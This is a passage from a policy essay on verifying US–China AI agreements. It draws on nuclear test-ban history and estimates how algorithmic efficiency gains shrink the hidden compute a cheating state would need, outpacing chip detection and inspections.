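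The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

American officials later described the standard they wanted as "adequate" or "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated arms limits for several presidents, told the Senate that the United States needed to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit, but did not need to detect every violation.

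How large an omission must be to matter depends on the situation. A few hidden missiles would barely have changed the balance between two superpowers with thousands of warheads each. In Syria, where the government was attacking its own towns in a civil war, dozens of undeclared munitions were a serious omission. A single night's attack on Ghouta reportedly killed 1,127 people (Global Issues, *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons*, 2025).

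### A hidden AI project that keeps getting smaller

To apply Nitze's standard to AI, negotiators would have to estimate how large a hidden project must be to matter, how long it would take, and how soon a verifier would find it. At the rate used earlier, 60,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. If that were the smallest run worth worrying about, a verifier who could find 60,000 hidden chips and get them switched off within 24 days would meet the standard.

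But better algorithms would soon reduce the number of chips that such a project needs. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. After t years, the work that needs 60,000 chips today would therefore need:

60,000 / 6ᵗ

That is 10,000 chips after one year and about 1,700 after two. The table compares these numbers with what the methods for finding hidden chips can detect. The third column uses the earlier balance for a country with about a million chips, with an alarm set at two standard errors.

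| Years from now | Chips needed to do the work in 24 days | Chance that the chip balance raises an alarm | What the site looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | More than 99% | A very large data centre |
| 1 | 10,000 | 13% | Near the limit of what satellites can reliably find |
| 2 | 1,700 | 3% | Not much more conspicuous than a hospital or supermarket |
| 3 | 280 | 2% | Three shipping containers |

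An honest country would set off the same alarm about 2% of the time, so after three years the balance would give no useful information about a project of this kind. The verifier's methods would be as good as before, but the project would be too small for them to detect.

Random inspections would face the same problem. With sixfold gains each year, work that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. By Parshall's estimates, inspectors would then need to visit about fifteen times as often to catch it.

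A cheat could also use the gains to save time. If it kept all 60,000 chips, the work would take four days instead of 24 after one year, and 16 hours after two, which is far too short for governments to agree on a response. A cheat with 1,700 hidden chips could benefit from waiting. The work would take about 2.4 years if it started today. If the cheat left the chips switched off for a year and then used the better algorithms, it would need only another five months and would finish almost a year earlier. While switched off, the chips would use no electricity for an inspector to notice.

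The sixfold figure is an estimate from benchmark scores, and the true rate could be quite different. If the rate were threefold, the project would still need about 6,700 chips after two years, four times as many as in the table. A hidden team might also lag behind the best algorithms, since companies keep many of their methods secret.

That starting point may be too high, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train these models have typically been too high. An agreement that covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of these models, and a verifier who relied on the public estimates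 would have looked for projects larger than the real ones.

How much hidden chips matter depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of what other models can do, and training one takes fewer chips every year. Other dangers come from a state getting ahead of its rivals. Better algorithms help a state with 1,700 hidden chips, but they also help everyone with a million declared ones, so the hidden project may stay far behind. Verification that has become inadequate for keeping weapons help from novices could therefore remain adequate for keeping a state from secretly taking the lead, unless the agreement itself holds the declared projects back.

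### How verification might keep up

People who develop verification tools think the problem is manageable. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that the tools can improve step by step, and that nuclear verification once looked just as daunting. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain from the field's success, but publishing failures is a good way to find out what the tools can do.

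The historical comparison is partly right. Amodo cites Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground explosions. Better seismology greatly reduced the doubt that had divided the two sides in 1963. But AI verifiers would have to keep improving their methods just to maintain the same level of certainty, because what they need to detect would keep getting smaller.

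Amodo's tools mostly check what declared chips are doing. To cover what they miss, it would combine them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Four independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a hidden project would together have a 76% chance. If the cheat knew how to avoid two of them, the chance would fall to 51%, which may still be enough to deter a state with a lot to lose. But a smaller project gives off less heat, buys less equipment and employs fewer people, so all four chances could fall together.

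A hidden project also needs computing power for more than its final training run. Its researchers have to run experiments, recover from failures and generate data, and the finished model is of little use until somebody runs it. If the final run used only a tenth of the project's computing power, and the project had to finish all its work within the same 24 days, it would need 600,000 chips today and about 17,000 in two years. It could use fewer chips by working over a longer period, but it would then have to stay hidden for longer. This argument is strong for projects that aim at an economic or military lead, because they would have to run many copies of the model. It is weaker when a single copy could do great harm, or when the project can copy most of its methods from published work.

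Daley considers a more modest kind of agreement, in which the United States and China would tell each other before starting any training run above a certain size but could still carry it out. Missing a small hidden run would do less damage than under a ban, because both sides would keep developing AI and neither would have given up much by trusting the other. The parties would also decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. Daley acknowledges that this works only if both sides value advance warning. A state that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to announce its progress.

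Negotiators could also lower the limits as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with a very low limit, requiring states to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The project in the table could shrink a lot and still exceed that limit, but the rule would also cover many ordinary businesses and universities, any of which might omit something by mistake.

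A verifier can work out how long a given detection limit would remain adequate. Suppose a dangerous project needs 60,000 chips today and that number falls sixfold each year. If the verifier can reliably find any hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, its methods remain adequate for one year. If it can find clusters of 1,000, they remain adequate for about 2.3 years. Each tenfold improvement in detection adds about 15 months.

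Slower algorithmic progress would allow more time. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, the same tenfold improvement would take more than three years. An agreement might itself slow this progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent gains, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The draft treaty would also restrict some research on algorithms directly, but its verifiers would then have to show that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms.
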